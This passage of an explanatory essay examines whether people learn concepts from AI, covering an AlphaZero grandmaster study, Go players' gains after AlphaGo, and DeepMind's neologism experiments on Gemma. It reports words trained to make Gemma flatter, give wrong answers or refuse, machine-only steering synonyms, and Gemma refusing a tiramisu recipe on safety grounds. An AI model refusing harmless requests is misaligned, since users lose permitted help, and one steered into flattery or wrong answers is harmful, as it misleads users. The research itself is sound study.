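The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

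In one of the layers, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer, which gave some reason to expect new concepts. But both the count and the filter measure what appears in games, and a player may understand an idea that she rarely has a chance to use or thinks unsound. The filter is therefore better evidence that people don't use a concept in play than that they couldn't think of it.

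### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions in classical chess, blitz (very fast chess) or women's classical chess, according to the position paper on new words by Hewitt and colleagues. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts so that the study could cover 13 in all.

In the first phase, players solved about four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

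| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(For the fourth player Schut and colleagues give a gain of 6 per cent, apparently because they counted one extra puzzle out of 16.)

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move by the usual principles. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen (9 points on the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points) and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose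 if the pawn had not moved.

The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural". Players in the group also called the ideas clever, new, and hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

### What the players may have learned

Four players are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would learn, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation from 13 whole-number changes with this pattern cannot give a figure much below 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still reasonable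 evidence that the players improved, but much weaker evidence than the reported error suggests.

It is harder to tell why the players improved. In the second phase, they saw puzzle after puzzle in which the obvious move was wrong. A player who learned only to distrust the obvious move would do better in the third phase, whatever concepts the puzzles contained. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and answer that players this strong already look routinely for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by adding a comparison group of grandmasters, much as they had compared AI students who studied a concept with AI students who studied random positions. This would have taken up some of the few hours that such players can spare.

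Even if the players learned something specific to the puzzles, it may not have been AlphaZero's concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, and say this description may be incomplete. A player could solve two more puzzles from the group without seeing any connection between them. A stricter test would mix positions that show the concept with similar positions that do not, and ask the player to sort them.

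Schut and colleagues also drew a graph linking the new concept to concepts that people have already labelled, much as a historian explains an old text in familiar terms. The bishop concept is linked to "space", roughly how much of the board a side controls, and to recapturing pieces.

The players were mostly surprised by new uses of familiar ideas. Grandmasters know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero combined the two in positions where people would not. Schut and colleagues suggest that this is partly because AlphaZero and people differ in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. If so, the players' learning was closer to diSessa's account, in which a student finds out where an intuition she already has applies, than to the change from one concept of heat to two. A grandmaster who has grasped the bishop puzzle can explain it in ordinary chess vocabulary,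 as in the explanation above.

The fixed study time probably limited what the players could learn. Schut and colleagues suggest that unlimited time might have given them deeper insight, and that letting them try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies would help. The players saw only AlphaZero's preferred line, but students often need to know why their own answers fail. Baser's more successful class in Turkey spent much of its time on this.

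### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have had much longer to learn from AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it. Over the following year or so, strong Go programs became available for players to study with.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go players had adapted to AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) then studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers scored each move with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. If KataGo gives its own best move a 55 per cent chance of winning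 and the player's move 52 per cent, the player's move scores 100 − 3 = 97.

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a new sequence and subtracting its number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50. This score had been falling for decades, because it takes longer to play something new as more games are recorded, but then it jumped.

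The new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, a move that broke with all earlier games was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

Players could have achieved much of this by memorizing what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tried to rule that out in several ways:

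- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50 as well as in the opening. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so there is no stored answer to recall.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if they had been played before 2016, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

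The first of these tests is weaker than it looks, because memorizing KataGo's moves can raise the average even if a player's other moves don't improve. Suppose a player makes three moves that differ from KataGo's, scoring 99, 97 and 92, an average of 96. If he memorizes KataGo's move for the third position, that move drops out of the comparison. The average of the other two is 98, although he plays them as before.

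The tests on later moves are stronger, because a player in a new position has to work something out. But a Go board is large, and a new position can contain a familiar pattern in one corner. A player who had learned many such patterns, or a few rules of thumb, would pass these tests without understanding the reasons behind the program's moves. The records contain only moves, so they can show that people took up new ways of playing but not how they understood them. Lee said after the match that he had wondered whether the moves he knew were right, which is evidence of doubt but not of a new concept.

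KataGo also scores the moves, so a player who came to play more like an AI program would score better partly for that reason. This matters less than it would in most subjects, because KataGo does win games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* mentions reports of players cheating with AI programs, especially when matches moved online during the pandemic. Cheating would look like learning in the scores, but the improvement began several years before the pandemic.

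Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the improvement, but the timing makes it likely, because quality had been nearly flat for so long. Experts can probably learn a lot from an AI system that nobody has explained to them, provided they can study its choices for years and test what they learn in their own games.

### The case for new words

Neither the grandmasters nor the Go players needed a new word. Schut and colleagues say their study avoided the need for new language because strong players can learn ideas from examples, but that other subjects may require it. Hewitt and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, think new words will usually be necessary. One of them, Been Kim, also worked on the chess study.

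Hewitt and colleagues argue that familiar words can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues say this name could lead people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment, while a new label would remind them that the two may differ in ways nobody has discovered. The Florentines' "degree of heat" can mislead modern readers in the same way.

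Some people expect AI models to converge on human concepts as they grow, which would make new words unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that AI systems that outperform people are likely to move further from human concepts. The evidence from AlphaZero supports both views, since its network contains many human concepts that nobody taught it and apparently some that people lack. Others would rather have a complete map of a network's parts than new words. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped all the connections between the nerve cells of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand the worm from the map.

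The most serious objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, but argue that without a short word the description is too cumbersome to use or to combine with other words. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to define a house every time.

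This concession makes their argument less radical than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If a description is always available, a new word is only a convenience, like "dax" in Fodor's example. They do not try to show that some of an AI model's concepts have no such description, which would be a stronger claim. The convenience still matters a great deal to someone who has to judge hundreds of decisions by an AI system, for much the same reason that physicists say "temperature" instead of repeating its definition.

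In the first trials, researchers taught new words to Gemma, one of Google's AI models. One word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma later scored those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely *not* good.

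For a tiramisu recipe, the second request produced a refusal on safety grounds. A reader can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. But Hewitt and colleagues didn't need the word to learn this, because they already had Gemma's scores, and refusals were often at the bottom.

### Seven new words

The later experiments test the method more thoroughly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to a small version of Gemma, a language model. Language models store each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjusted only the new word's numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and then an answer of the desired kind. They used 2,100 examples for each new word.

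The measure of success was how far the new word moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, as a percentage of the full distance. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing the average down to about 2 sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about what each word meant, and a larger AI model condensed the resulting descriptions into one. They also asked Gemma separately for single-word synonyms. To check whether the descriptions and synonyms were accurate, they replaced the new word in the request with its description or synonym and measured the effect again.

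| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's own descriptions of these words worked nearly as well as the words themselves, which is surprising because Gemma had never seen a description of any of them. This looks like a promising way to find out what an AI model has learned, since people can read the descriptions.

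But the test measures whether a description works on Gemma, and a description can do that without giving a person the right meaning. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, the highest in the table. It told Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of random characters, to cut its answers short and to make spelling mistakes. It scored so high because such replies count as wrong. A person who read it would conclude that the word meant something like "gibberish", although the training examples were simply incorrect answers.

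When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger Google AI model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. To these AI models "lack" meant something like "brief", and no English speaker uses it that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person could learn to use "lack" to get short answers, but an explanation that used the word this way would confuse her.

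All seven words stand for things that people understand well, such as length and flattery, so the experiments show that people can teach an AI model a new word for a human concept. Teaching a person one of the model's own concepts is a different task and needs a different test, in which the person has to do something new.

One word came closer to a machine's own concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on a new word for answers that Gemini scored as more probable than a reference answer, a quality people have no word for. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it had only five examples in the request. The researchers could also combine the word with others, for example to request an answer that was both short and probable in this sense.

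Someone could use this word every day and still be unable to say which of two answers Gemini would assign a higher probability. The word would then be a placeholder for her in Carey's sense, like "quantity of heat" in Nadia's first lesson. She might learn more by guessing which answer in each of many pairs was more probable, then checking the probabilities Gemini had assigned. Those probabilities would do for her what the thermometer did for Nadia. If she then did well on new pairs, and better than people who had only read many of Gemini's answers, that would be good evidence that she had learned the concept and not just the word.
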